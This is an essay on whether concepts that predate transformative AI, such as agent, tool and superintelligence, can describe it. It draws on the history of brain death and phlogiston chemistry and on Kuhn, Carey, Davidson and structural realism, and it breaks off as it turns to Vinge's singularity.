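# Whether existing concepts can describe transformative AI

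## What it means for a concept to fail

People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on concepts that predate it, such as agent, goal, tool, intelligence, person and economic growth. Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers expect these concepts to break down, as several older scientific concepts did. Others expect them to hold, and others think people should start building replacements now. To judge between these views, we need to know what it means for a concept to fail, and medicine has an unusually well-documented case.

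Until the 1950s, doctors had little practical need to decide which bodily function separates the living from the dead. When a patient's brain failed, breathing stopped and then the heart stopped, and when the heart failed first, all brain function soon ended too. The mechanical ventilator, which pumps air into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe, allowed a patient's heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues observe in their *Introduction* to a 2023 book on socially disruptive technologies that such a patient had features typical of the dead (no responsiveness, no brain activity) and a feature typical of the living (a heartbeat). The words "dead" and "alive" therefore both fitted the same patient, even though each excludes the other.

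The French physicians Mollaret and Goulon described the condition in 1959 as *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma, according to *Brain death*. In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee proposed counting it as death. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) shows that the committee's main reasons were practical: the burden on patients and families, and the cost of care. Doctors had no settled way to withdraw support from a living comatose patient. Transplant surgeons were in a worse position. In May 1968 a team in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a brain haemorrhage from a fall, about twenty hours after he reached the hospital. His family had not consented, and they sued for wrongful death. The physicians won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was already dead when they operated. By then Kansas had written brain death into its statutes, and a uniform act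 of 1981 is now law in thirty-seven states.

### Concepts, words, theories and beliefs

A *concept* is a way of sorting and thinking about things. A word can express it, and several people can share it. A *framework* is a set of concepts, theories and measures that people use together to describe a subject. Death, for example, is a concept, and the framework that staff in an intensive care unit use for it also includes a theory of what the brain does for the body and a set of bedside tests.

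A concept differs from the word for it. One concept can have several names. "Brain death", "total brain failure" and "death by neurologic criteria" are rival names for the same condition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Definition of Death*. One word can also express two concepts. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order left existing legal definitions unchanged, as Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*, so the new term expresses the same concept as the old one. But AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

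In the older sense, *superintelligence* (ASI) means AI far more capable than people across nearly all tasks, though some definitions compare it with large groups of experts. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though its definitions also vary. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and a *discontinuity* is a change much larger or faster than expected from past trends. These terms are not interchangeable, because AGI might spread so slowly that nobody would call it transformative for decades, and transformative AI might arrive along a smooth trend. Each definition also relies on an existing standard of comparison, such as human tasks, groups of experts, the industrial revolution or past trends, so any reason to doubt these standards is also a reason to doubt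 the definitions.

A theory can be false even if the concepts it uses remain usable. Many defenders of brain death argued that the brain integrates the organs into one organism, so a body without a working brain is no longer an organism. Critics led by the neurologist Alan Shewmon replied that bodies in this state heal wounds and fight infections, and that a few have gestated a fetus, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* recounts. A doctor whom Shewmon persuades rejects this theory but can still use the concept of brain death to identify the same patients.

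A concept is hard to separate from people's beliefs about the thing it describes. In *What is conceptual disruption?*, Marchiori and Scharp (2024) separate the two using "constitutive principles", which are claims that everyone who shares a concept presupposes and expects others to presuppose. If someone sincerely denies that dogs are animals, listeners have some reason to suspect that the speaker means something else by "dog". They have no such reason if someone denies that dogs make good pets, which is only a belief about dogs. The test is rough, since the first speaker may just have very odd opinions.

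The idea is useful because a constitutive principle can be false. The everyday concept of time includes the principle that two events are either simultaneous for every observer or for none, which physics has shown to be false. People still use the concept without trouble because the error never shows in daily life. Such an error can go unnoticed for centuries, until a discovery or a new machine exposes it. The old concept of death, for example, included the false principle that breathing and heartbeat end together.

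### Five jobs, one example

Calling a concept good or bad is not very informative unless we say what it is good or bad for. *Adequacy* is how well a concept does a stated job. Concepts have at least five jobs: picking a thing out, describing it, predicting what it will do, explaining it, and guiding action. The concept of brain death, for example, does some of these jobs better than others.

The concept of brain death identifies patients well. British doctors define it by the loss of brainstem function and American law by the loss of whole-brain function, but doctors in both countries test for the same things: loss of consciousness, of brainstem reflexes and of the drive to breathe. The concept also guides action. *Death pluralism* counts at least 83 countries with protocols for the diagnosis, and doctors switch off ventilators and surgeons remove organs based on it.

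Brain death does worse as a description. The American act requires the irreversible loss of "all functions of the entire brain", but many patients who meet the clinical tests still release the hormone vasopressin in a regulated way, which requires a working hypothalamus. Some defenders reply that this is "activity" rather than "function", and others that "all" was meant to cover only the critical functions. Both replies look like repairs made after the fact. As for prediction, the brainstem school held that once the brain as a whole is lost, the decay of the body is only a matter of time. That may be true, but it gives little idea of how much time. Doctors declared Jahi McMath dead under California law in 2013, on neurological grounds, and again under New Jersey law in 2018, on circulatory ones.

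The concept is weakest at explanation. People who agree that these patients are dead still disagree about why, including whether the thing that died was an organism or a person. Clinton argues that the drafters of the 1981 act deliberately avoided the question so that states would adopt the text. The strategy worked but caused problems later. Some families and physicians reject the diagnosis, and an attempt to revise the act began in 2020 and stopped in 2023 without a consensus. A concept can therefore guide action for decades without agreement on what justifies it, though that disagreement may eventually make it less useful as a guide. Similarly, the concept of an "agent" could help people predict what an AI system will do next but mislead them about who should be held responsible for what it does.

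### Gap, overlap and misalignment

*Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster, Brey and colleagues, 2023) names three ways a new technology can make existing concepts fail.

In a *conceptual gap*, no existing concept fits the new thing. Van de Poel and colleagues give the example of voice assistants. People feel upset when someone abuses one, as they would if it were a person. They also ask the manufacturer to design it responsibly, for instance so that a female voice does not answer harassment with patient politeness. There seems to be no concept for a thing that calls for both the sympathy we feel for persons and the responsible design we ask for in products.

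In a *conceptual overlap*, two or more existing concepts fit the same thing but conflict with each other. Hopster and colleagues point to social robots, which people perceive as in some sense alive while knowing that they are not. This is a milder case than the ventilator, since informed people have no real doubt about whether the robot is alive. An AI system that carries out long tasks unsupervised is a harder case than the robot because it looks like an agent but is also somebody's product, and people apply very different norms to agents and products.

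*Conceptual misalignment* is less visible. It occurs when an existing concept still applies and people know how to use it, but it no longer does what they need. Responsibility, for example, traditionally requires both control and awareness. Suppose an autonomous military drone mistakes a civilian building for a military target and attacks it. The commander did not control the drone's choice, and the drone lacks the required awareness. Under the traditional concept, nobody is responsible, which most people find unacceptable. Some philosophers would accept this conclusion and give up the belief that such gaps in responsibility are always bad. Others would revise the concept of control so that designers must keep "meaningful human control" over the machine and remain answerable for what it does.

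Hopster and colleagues concede that people may apply these labels differently, with one person seeing a gap where another sees an overlap. They add that an overlap can be harmless or even useful where different fields need different interpretations. They also borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and its conceptions, which are rival interpretations of the same concept. For example, "justice as fairness" is one conception of justice. Some disagreements about AGI may be between conceptions. Two laboratories that set different thresholds for "most cognitive tasks" can still share the concept well enough to know what they disagree about.

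One philosopher called brain death an overlap and another called it a gap. Marchiori and Scharp think both were right, but about different moments. At first, two rules for death conflicted, since a patient on a ventilator was dead by the rule about unaided breathing and alive by the rule about heartbeat. Experts then redefined death by brain activity, which removed the contradiction but left no name for dead patients whose hearts were still beating. The term "brain death" filled that gap. Marchiori and Scharp admit that they simplify this medical history. The same sequence occurred in astronomy. When telescopes revealed many Pluto-like objects beyond Neptune, the assumption that there are few planets clashed with the facts. Astronomers redefined "planet", which left Pluto without a category, and then introduced "dwarf planet".

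They prefer the word "conflict" to "overlap", because concepts can overlap without any problem (a brown dog is both brown and a dog) and because a single concept can conflict with the facts. They also deny that confusion is a reliable sign that a concept has failed. When astronomers first hypothesised planets around other stars, "planet" meant something that orbits the sun, so everyone agreed that a new term was necessary and nobody was confused. In 2011, neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light puzzled physicists, but the cause was a badly attached cable. People's confusion or confidence about AI is therefore weak evidence of whether their concepts have failed.

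Whether our concepts have a gap also depends on what we need them for. Planets around other stars always fit the concept of a physical object in orbit, but astronomers lacked a category precise enough for their work. Similarly, a superintelligence would at least be a physical system with a history and an electricity supply, so the claim that no concept fits it has to mean that none fits closely enough for some purpose.

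### How far a failure spreads, and how urgent it is

Marchiori and Scharp argue that disruption can occur at three levels: a single concept, a cluster of linked concepts such as life and death, or the whole conceptual scheme, when something appears that does not fit anywhere in it. Disruption spreads between linked concepts. If social robots unsettle the concept of a person, they may next unsettle agency, and then responsibility, which depends on agency.

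They use "severity" to mean how urgently people need to change their concepts. A gap in the whole scheme counts as mild, a gap in a cluster or a single concept as moderate, and a conflict at either of those two levels as severe. A gap in the whole scheme is mild because people can add a concept without changing the others. Engineers who create a new material, for example, know that no existing name fits, so they coin one. The gap around privacy was moderate because, before Warren and Brandeis wrote about it in 1890, people could get by with a makeshift blend of liberty, dignity and confidentiality. The case of the patient on the ventilator was severe because the doctors had to act, and no makeshift could resolve the contradiction of "alive and dead".

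Superintelligence fits this scale badly. If it fell outside every existing concept, the disruption would rate as mild, provided that people noticed the gap. But they might keep calling it a tool or an agent, and the gap would then do harm because nobody felt uncertain. Marchiori and Scharp call their ratings "merely indicative" and expect greater severity where foundational concepts, such as moral ones, are at stake. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't address the possibility that people won't notice the gap.

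### Three different worries

When someone warns that human concepts will fail for superintelligence, it is worth asking which of three things they mean, because the remedies differ.

People who say a concept fails may mean that our words are wrong. Calling every federal chatbot a "super intelligence" is a trivial example, and a notion of responsibility that leaves nobody answerable for a drone strike is a serious one. In such cases, people understand what they are describing well enough but need better terms for it. Philosophers call deliberately creating those terms conceptual engineering.

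People who say that our concepts fail may instead mean that our theories are wrong. Someone could have a useful concept of superintelligence and still be mistaken about whether such a system would seek power or how much it would raise economic growth. We settle questions like these with evidence, and new vocabulary does not help much. But problems with theories can be hard to separate from problems with words, since a theory may change so deeply that its central terms no longer translate fully into the old ones. Philosophers of science call this incommensurability.

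The remaining worry is that we cannot imagine a superintelligence at all. This can mean that nobody will think of it beforehand or, more radically, that nobody will be able to describe it even once it is here. The history of brain death supports only the first claim. Before the ventilator existed, doctors had no category for a dead patient with a beating heart. Once such patients existed, doctors could describe them in words they already had: a beating heart, no breathing without the machine, no reflexes, and a flat electroencephalogram. But they had not yet decided how to classify these patients or what they owed them. A superintelligence might likewise be hard to classify but easy enough to describe.

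## How scientific concepts change and what survives

The redefinition of death changed one concept and a few of its neighbours. Some changes in science have replaced a whole group of connected concepts within a generation or two, so that later readers can hardly follow the older texts. People who expect AI to break existing concepts often have such episodes in mind. But something survived each time, and philosophers disagree about what.

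### Normal science, crisis and revolution

The best-known account of how scientific concepts change comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962; third edition 1996). Kuhn thought that scientists spend most of their time on *normal science*, solving puzzles within a framework they take for granted, which he called a *paradigm*. The paradigm supplies both the puzzles and the tools for solving them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Thomas Kuhn*). Especially worrying puzzles that resist solution are called *anomalies*. If researchers lose confidence that the paradigm can deal with them, the field enters a *crisis*. If they then adopt a rival paradigm, the change is a *revolution*.

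In a standard example, eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the escape of a substance they called phlogiston. A metal heated in air turns into a dull powder, the calx, and they took this to mean that the metal had lost its phlogiston. Heating the calx with charcoal restores the metal. They thought the charcoal supplied the missing phlogiston, since it burns almost completely and so seemed to be full of it. The theory gave a single explanation for burning, rusting and smelting. It also explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar, because it held that air can absorb only a limited amount of phlogiston.

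A calx weighs more than the metal it came from, which was a problem for the phlogiston theory. The chemist Guyton de Morveau suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Antoine Lavoisier argued instead that the metal absorbs something from the air, and by the end of the 1780s he had built a new chemistry around that substance, oxygen.

The choice was harder than this account makes it look. A chemist in 1785 was choosing between two theories that each included a hypothetical fluid. The philosopher Hasok Chang points out in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that phlogiston had detailed links with observations and laboratory operations, and that Lavoisier's own theory depended on caloric, a fluid of heat that nobody could observe either. Lavoisier thought that the heat of a fire was caloric escaping from oxygen gas as the oxygen combined with the fuel.

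Kuhn argued that neither logic nor neutral evidence forces scientists to choose a particular replacement for existing concepts, according to the *Editor's Introduction* to his last writings. Anomalies rule out some options but do not identify a single correct one.

In 1962 Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both described successive theories as "incommensurable", a word they had borrowed from mathematics, as Kuhn recalls in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982). The diagonal of a square is incommensurable with its side because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Many readers took the word to mean that nobody could rationally compare two such theories, which Kuhn repeatedly denied (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*). The mathematical meaning supports him, because incommensurable lengths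 can still be compared. The diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side, and anyone can calculate the ratio to as many decimal places as they like.

### When systems of kinds clash

Kuhn spent his later years making the idea of incommensurability more precise. In the later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "taxonomic incommensurability", the problem comes from how theories sort things into kinds. If the kinds of two theories cut across each other, a small group of interdefined terms in one theory has no translation in the other. Before Copernicus, for example, astronomers classed the sun and the moon as planets, but not the Earth. Afterwards they classed the Earth as a planet, the sun as a star and the moon as a satellite.

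A modern astronomer could define an old-style planet as any of the seven bodies on the ancient list, but Kuhn explains in *Dubbing and Redubbing* why adding this definition to the modern vocabulary falls short of a translation. A kind is useful because people can learn something from one member and expect it of the others. Ancient astronomers used their category of planets in this way, but nobody today would study the sun to learn about Mars. The old category can stay in the modern vocabulary only if it is kept separate from current scientific terms and reserved for historians.

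Historians can understand old theories because they can learn an old vocabulary as they would a foreign language, without translating it. Aristotle's physics, for example, looks absurd until the reader notices that the word usually translated as "motion" covers every change with a beginning and an end, including a patient's recovery as well as the fall of a stone. Kuhn's fairly modest claim is that anyone can come to understand what Aristotle meant, but may not be able to restate it in the vocabulary of modern physics.

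Kuhn's main example is Newton's "force", "mass" and "weight", which students have to learn together. Suppose one student learns from Newton's second law, *F = ma*, that a body's mass is the force on it divided by its acceleration. For that student, the law of gravity is a discovery about masses. A classmate learns that mass is whatever makes bodies attract one another, and so regards *F = ma* as the discovery. The two agree on every measurement and prediction. Now suppose the moon's orbit departs from their calculations. The first student will be willing to amend the law of gravity but will hardly be able to make sense of amending *F = ma*. The classmate will have the opposite reaction. If the calculations can be fixed only by changing both laws at once, neither student has the vocabulary to state the change.

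The moon did cause such a scare in 1747, when the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed adding a term to the law of gravity. He withdrew the proposal in 1749 after finding that his own approximation had been too crude. Kuhn's point doesn't depend on how that episode ended. People can agree about every case so far and still differ over what they would give up when a new one arrives. For example, two engineers might agree about which of today's programs are agents and then disagree about the next one.

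The *Editor's Introduction* describes incommensurability in Kuhn's mature view as "ubiquitous but local". It adds that Kuhn came to think scientific change looks revolutionary only from a great historical distance. If so, people living through a conceptual revolution may experience it as a series of adjustments.

### Translating Priestley

Joseph Priestley discovered several gases and was one of the last chemists to defend phlogiston. Le Moyne College's *Joseph Priestley (1733-1804)* reproduces a passage in which he compares his theory with his opponents'. In his theory, every metal contains phlogiston joined to a calx peculiar to that metal, whereas in theirs, metals are simple substances that turn into calces by absorbing pure air. Priestley evidently understood the theory he was rejecting, so the chemists could understand each other. Translation between the theories fails in a narrower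 way, which we can see by taking sentences one at a time.

| Sentence in phlogiston chemistry | Closest modern sentence | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|
| A candle burns brightly in dephlogisticated air. | A candle burns brightly in oxygen. | Nothing that affects whether it is true |
| Alkaline air dissolves in water. | Ammonia dissolves in water. | Nothing |
| Charcoal is rich in phlogiston. | Charcoal burns almost completely and can turn a calx into a metal. | The single cause that was meant to explain both facts |
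| A metal is a compound of its calx and phlogiston. | None. The metal is an element, and the calx is a compound that contains it. | The whole claim |

Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* translates several of Priestley's names for gases into modern ones. His "nitrous air" is nitric oxide, his "alkaline air" is ammonia and his "dephlogisticated air" is oxygen. A modern chemist could use these translations to repeat many of his experiments. But they work only for whole names, because the prefix "dephlogisticated" is hard to translate on its own. Common air is about 21 per cent oxygen and dephlogisticated air is nearly all oxygen, so the prefix seems to mean "with more oxygen". Yet nitrous air (NO) has one oxygen atom for each nitrogen atom, while "dephlogisticated nitrous air", or nitrous oxide (N₂O), has one for every two, so here the prefix goes with less oxygen.

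Phlogiston chemists grouped oxygen and nitrous oxide together as "dephlogisticated" gases because things burn well in both, which suggested that both had room for more phlogiston. Modern chemists recognise this shared behaviour, but they know of no single ingredient whose removal would turn common air into oxygen and nitric oxide into nitrous oxide.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed translating Priestley case by case. On his reading, "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen when Priestley reports breathing it and feeling light and easy afterwards, but to nothing when he describes it as air that has lost its phlogiston. Kuhn objected that this makes Priestley look incoherent, since he used one word throughout and had one idea in mind. Kitcher seems right about which gas Priestley had in his jar, and Kuhn about what Priestley thought it was.

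### How one person acquires a new concept

Kuhn died before finishing his last book, which he meant to support with research on how children acquire concepts. The psychologist Susan Carey argues in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011) that some changes in a child's thinking have the same structure as changes of scientific theory.

Many children have a single idea of heaviness where adults have two, weight and density. They are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. Whether an object floats in water depends on its density, which is its weight divided by its volume, so children with only one idea cannot find the rule. A 500-gram block of pine floats because its density is about 0.5 grams per cubic centimetre, less than water's 1, while a 5-gram steel bolt sinks because its density is about 7.8. The seventeenth-century experimenters of Florence had a similar problem with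 heat. Their "degree of heat" did not distinguish an object's temperature from the amount of heat in it, so they could not have said that a warm bath holds more heat than a cup of boiling tea.

This kind of split differs from ordinary refinement because the original concept doesn't survive it. Someone who learns to tell poodles from terriers still uses the concept of a dog, which covers both, but someone who has separated weight from density has no further use for the undivided idea of heaviness, which now seems confused. Carey adds that such splits always come together with mergers. Young children treat solid objects, liquids and air as fundamentally different, and they take matter to be whatever one can perceive and interact with. Once they think that all matter has weight and takes up space, they see that air is matter too. The concepts have to change together, which helps explain why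 many secondary school students never complete the change.

Learning usually means testing hypotheses, but someone who lacks a concept has no terms in which to state a hypothesis about it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that nobody ever learns a concept they cannot already formulate, and that the basic concepts must be innate. Carey argues that people can learn such concepts, through a process she calls *bootstrapping*. The learner first picks up a set of placeholder symbols and the relations between them, with little idea of what the symbols stand for. To a child who lacks the concepts, the formula *D = W/V* means only that something equals something divided by something.

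The learner then uses the placeholders to model things she can already observe, and the placeholders gradually acquire content. In one school curriculum that Carey describes, pupils work with drawings of boxes that contain dots. The number of boxes stands for volume, the number of dots for weight, and the number of dots per box for density. Eight dots in four boxes and eight dots in two boxes represent objects with the same weight but different densities, and the pupils can see the difference. The lessons also challenge the old idea. A pupil who insists that a grain of rice weighs 0 grams has to explain why fifty grains weigh something, and a sensitive balance then registers the weight of the ink in a signature.

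Scientists have bootstrapped new concepts too. Johannes Kepler suspected that the sun somehow drives the planets, and he coined the term *vis motrix* as a placeholder for a force about which he knew almost nothing else. He filled in the details by analogy with light and magnetism. Newton's gravity descends from this idea, but it explains why planets depart from straight-line motion, whereas Kepler wanted to know why they move at all. James Clerk Maxwell borrowed the mathematics of forces in a fluid to model Michael Faraday's electrical and magnetic effects. Children get their placeholders from adults who already have the concept, but Kepler had to coin his own because nobody yet had the concept of gravity.

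"Superintelligence" looks a lot like a placeholder, because its definition is little more than a comparison with human ability. Carey's cases suggest that such a term can acquire content, but Kepler had planetary orbits to work with, and it is unclear whether studying today's AI systems could give "superintelligence" content in the same way.

Carey (2011), in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, reports that some commentators on her theory doubted that children's concepts ever change discontinuously, while others thought they do so much more often than she had allowed. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, accept that people can learn new basic concepts, but think that other processes also achieve this and that bootstrapping is really several processes. Carey, Margolis and Laurence all agree that people sometimes acquire concepts they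 could not have defined beforehand, but how often this happens remains an open question.

### Replacing a whole system

Carey explains how one person moves from one system of concepts to another. In *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992), the philosopher Paul Thagard examined how the system as a whole changes. He described it as a tree of kinds (a whale is a mammal, a mammal is an animal) joined to a tree of parts and wholes, and he ranked conceptual changes by how much they alter this structure. Adding a new example or belief is a small change, and adding a concept is a larger one. Moving a concept to a different branch is larger still, as when Copernicus made the Earth a planet. The most drastic change is to alter the principle that organizes the tree, as Darwin did when he grouped species by descent instead of resemblance.

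The chemical revolution reversed part of the tree. Chemists had thought of a calx as part of a metal, but in Lavoisier's system the metal was part of the calx. Thagard traced how Lavoisier developed that system between 1772 and 1789, from a few conjectures alongside the old theory to a complete rival with its own names. Chemists could then compare the two systems as wholes. In Thagard's view, they switched because the new one was more coherent, meaning that its hypotheses explained more of the evidence with fewer special assumptions. He wrote a computer program to make this comparison, and it accepted Lavoisier's hypotheses and rejected phlogiston.

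Thagard's account improves on Kuhn's early picture by showing how the switch from phlogiston to oxygen could be both large and reasonable. But Thagard took the facts and hypotheses for his computer program from Lavoisier's attack on phlogiston. The program's result is therefore good evidence that Lavoisier argued well, but much weaker evidence that his opponents had no comparable case.

### Does reference survive?

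Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave a reason to think that a word can keep referring to the same thing even when the whole system of concepts around it is replaced. On their causal theory of reference, a word such as "gold" gets its meaning partly from samples. People apply the word to some pieces of metal, and from then on it refers to whatever is of the same kind, even if nobody knows what makes it the same kind. Someone who said "gold" in 1750 was therefore talking about the element with atomic number 79. Old and new theories can contradict each other about everything else and still be about the same thing, so we can say which is closer to the truth.

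Philosophers have often assumed that the causal theory of reference disposes of incommensurability, so McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, finds it surprising that Kuhn endorsed parts of the theory in several later essays. Kuhn agreed that it works almost perfectly for "gold" but thought it fails for "water", at least as chemists used the word. In 1750 they divided substances roughly into what we now call solids, liquids and gases, and being liquid was essential to water. "H₂O" also covers ice and steam. To pick out what an eighteenth-century chemist called water, we have to say "liquid H₂O", which uses two properties, and then we need to know which properties are essential, a question the causal theory was supposed to avoid. Kuhn admits that "water" has worked much like "gold" in everyday speech, so his objection applies to experts' terms but not to ordinary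 words.

Phlogiston is a harder test. If the word is defined as whatever leaves a burning body, it refers to nothing. But in the 1780s several chemists identified phlogiston with "inflammable air", now called hydrogen. Priestley used a lens to heat a calx of lead in this gas. The gas disappeared and the calx became metal, as the theory predicted, although he missed the water that had also formed. If chemists had tied the word to that gas and dropped the rest of the theory, "phlogiston" might now be our name for hydrogen.

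Lavoisier coined the word "oxygen" from the Greek for "acid-former" because he thought every acid contains it. Even Priestley, who disputed much of Lavoisier's chemistry, considered this probable, but hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen. Chemists dropped the false principle and kept the word, whereas they abandoned both the theory of phlogiston and the term.

The causal theory of reference answers the claim that a new theory must change what its terms refer to. It is less helpful for predicting which words will last, because in chemistry that depended partly on what later chemists chose to keep. People can also refer to the same thing as later scientists while knowing little about it: a goldsmith in 1750 who talked about gold was talking about element 79, but could not have predicted anything from its atomic number.

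### Does an untranslatable scheme make sense?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1973) rejects the idea of rival conceptual schemes, arguing that we can make no sense of a language that is wholly untranslatable into ours. When we start to interpret a stranger, we know only which sentences the stranger accepts and in what circumstances. We can't work out what the sentences mean without knowing what the stranger believes, or what the stranger believes without knowing what the sentences mean. Davidson thinks that an interpreter therefore has to assume that the stranger is right about most things, and match the stranger's sentences with truths. He calls this assumption charity.

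In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and a friend admires the "handsome yawl". The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands. If the friend can see the boat clearly, we conclude that he uses "yawl" in his own way, because otherwise we would have to assume he had made an odd mistake. All interpretation involves balancing what we take people's words to mean against what we take them to believe. If even the most charitable interpretation could not match a creature's noises with truths, we would have no reason to call the noises a language. An intermediary would not help. If a Saturnian whose language we can translate told us that he could translate Plutonian, which we cannot, we would have to wonder whether we had understood him.

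Davidson grants that we can make sense of partial failures of translation against a background of successful translation. But he thinks no evidence could force us to attribute such a failure to a difference in concepts rather than just in beliefs. He also teases Kuhn for describing pre-revolutionary science so well in post-revolutionary language.

Davidson's argument is effective against Kuhn's early remark that scientists with different paradigms live in different worlds. The later Kuhn can accept most of it, since he expects most of any two vocabularies to overlap. He replies to Davidson's teasing that a historian teaches readers the old terms rather than translating them. The word "dephlogisticated" supports him, because a modern chemist can learn to apply it to both gases without finding a synonym for it. The remaining dispute is whether we could also translate everything we can learn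 to say, and Davidson gives no separate argument that we could.

Davidson's argument also starts from the evidence an interpreter has. It shows that we could never recognise a totally alien conceptual scheme as one. The conclusion that no such scheme could exist requires a further premise, that every language is in principle recognisable to us. Davidson believed this too, but people who think that some minds might be beyond our understanding are unlikely to accept it.

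### Do the equations survive?

John Worrall looked for continuity in the mathematics of scientific theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* presents his 1989 view as a way to take two opposing arguments seriously. One is that successful theories are presumably close to the truth, since otherwise, as Putnam put it, their success would be a miracle. The other is that many successful theories turned out to be badly wrong about what the world contains. Worrall's view, *structural realism*, is that we should believe in the relations a theory's equations express and be much more cautious about the things that stand in those relations.

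His example is the French physicist Augustin Fresnel, who in the 1820s worked out how much light a transparent surface reflects. Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid filling all of space. Take light that strikes glass at an angle *i* and bends to an angle *r* inside it, with its vibrations parallel to the surface. Leaving aside the sign, the strength of the reflected wave as a share of the incoming one is

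sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*).

For light arriving at 45 degrees on ordinary glass, with a refractive index of 1.5, *r* is about 28.1 degrees and the formula gives 0.30. The energy of a wave depends on the square of its strength, so the glass reflects about 9 per cent of this light. Fresnel took 0.30 to be a ratio between the movements of ether particles, whereas in Maxwell's theory it is a ratio between the strengths of two electric fields. The formula stayed the same when physicists later gave up the ether.

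Fresnel's equations came through intact, which is unusual. Newton's survive only as approximations. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, the momentum of a body is its mass times its velocity, as Newton had it, multiplied by a factor that depends on its speed *v* and the speed of light *c*:

γ = 1 / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

The Earth travels around the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, γ exceeds 1 by about 5 parts in a billion. The same factor applies to clocks, so a clock moving this fast would lose about a sixth of a second in a year. At nine tenths of the speed of light, γ is about 2.29, so Newton's formula gives less than half of the true momentum.

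The concept of mass did not survive as neatly as the numbers did. In Newton's physics, a body's mass is the same for every observer, and momentum is mass times velocity. In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field pointed out that relativity satisfies each claim with a different quantity. A one-kilogram body has a "rest mass" of one kilogram for every observer. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the same body has a "relativistic mass" of 2.29 kilograms, which is the quantity that keeps momentum equal to mass times velocity. Newton's word covers both, much as a child's "heavy" covers both weight and density. At the Earth's orbital speed, this body's two masses differ by only 5 micrograms, so Newton could not have noticed. Most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass alone, but they could have kept the word for relativistic mass instead. Kuhn had this sort of change in mind when he warned that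 the new equations look like revisions of the old ones even though some of their symbols refer to nature differently.

Critics doubt how much the survival of equations proves. Stemeroff (2022) cites the philosopher Stathis Psillos's worry that scientists may keep old structure simply because it is practical. That explanation fits Fresnel's case poorly, because in 1875 Hendrik Lorentz derived Fresnel's results from Maxwell's theory, without the elastic solid. It would be odd for a formula kept only for convenience to also follow from different premises.

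A more obvious limit is that phlogiston chemistry had no equations that could survive. James Ladyman, himself a structural realist, replies that it still had a structure. Its supporters grouped burning, rusting and breathing together and treated smelting as the reverse process, and modern chemists do much the same with oxidation and reduction. This seems right, but it broadens "structure" to include patterns that a sympathetic historian has to find, which are harder to check than equations.

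### Picking out the survivors beforehand

The causal theory and structural realism identify what survived in retrospect. But to know which of today's concepts will last, we have to identify them while the current framework is still in use.

Structural realism suggests trusting a theory's equations more than its account of what the world contains. In 1900 this would have been good advice about Newton's mechanics up to a point, but it would not have helped anyone find that point. The speed of light does not appear in *F = ma*, so nobody could have worked out from the formula alone that an error of five parts in a billion at low speeds would grow to a factor of more than two near the speed of light.

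Psillos suggests looking at which assumptions scientists needed to get their results, and he thinks they could often tell at the time. When Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace published their measurements of heat in 1783, they left open whether heat was a fluid or a motion of particles, because the measurements came out the same either way. A careful reader could have seen that the results did not depend on caloric, the supposed fluid. But an assumption can seem indispensable merely because nobody has conceived of an alternative, and the philosopher Kyle Stanford points to cases in which the best judges were wrong. Maxwell understood the equations of light as well as anyone alive, and he thought the existence of the ether was beyond doubt.

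It is just as hard to tell in advance whether an anomaly requires a new concept. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune within about a degree of where he had predicted. In 1859 he reported that Mercury's orbit also strays from Newton's predictions, and he again proposed unseen bodies. Astronomers searched for decades and found nothing that could account for it. The discrepancy, about 43 seconds of arc per century, remained unexplained until 1915, when Einstein's general theory of relativity replaced Newton's concept of gravity.

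In 1859 the anomaly in Mercury's orbit looked like the earlier one in Uranus's, and Urbain Le Verrier reasonably treated it the same way, by proposing undiscovered matter. The discovery of Neptune explained Uranus's orbit, but explaining Mercury's took a new theory, general relativity. Someone deciding whether a strange AI system calls for one more category or a new framework is in much the same position as Le Verrier. A rule for telling the two cases apart would be more convincing if somebody applied it to a framework still in use, recorded the answer, and waited to see whether it was right.

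## The view that superintelligence is beyond our concepts

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "a point where our old models must be discarded" in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought we would have to replace our existing theories, not just add to them. Many people who now say that superintelligence is beyond our concepts hold some version of this claim. Some steps in the argument for it are stronger than others.

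### From faster minds to different minds

Vinge began by predicting that technology would soon produce minds more intelligent than ours, whether in a computer, in a large network and its users, in people closely linked to computers, or in biologically improved brains. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

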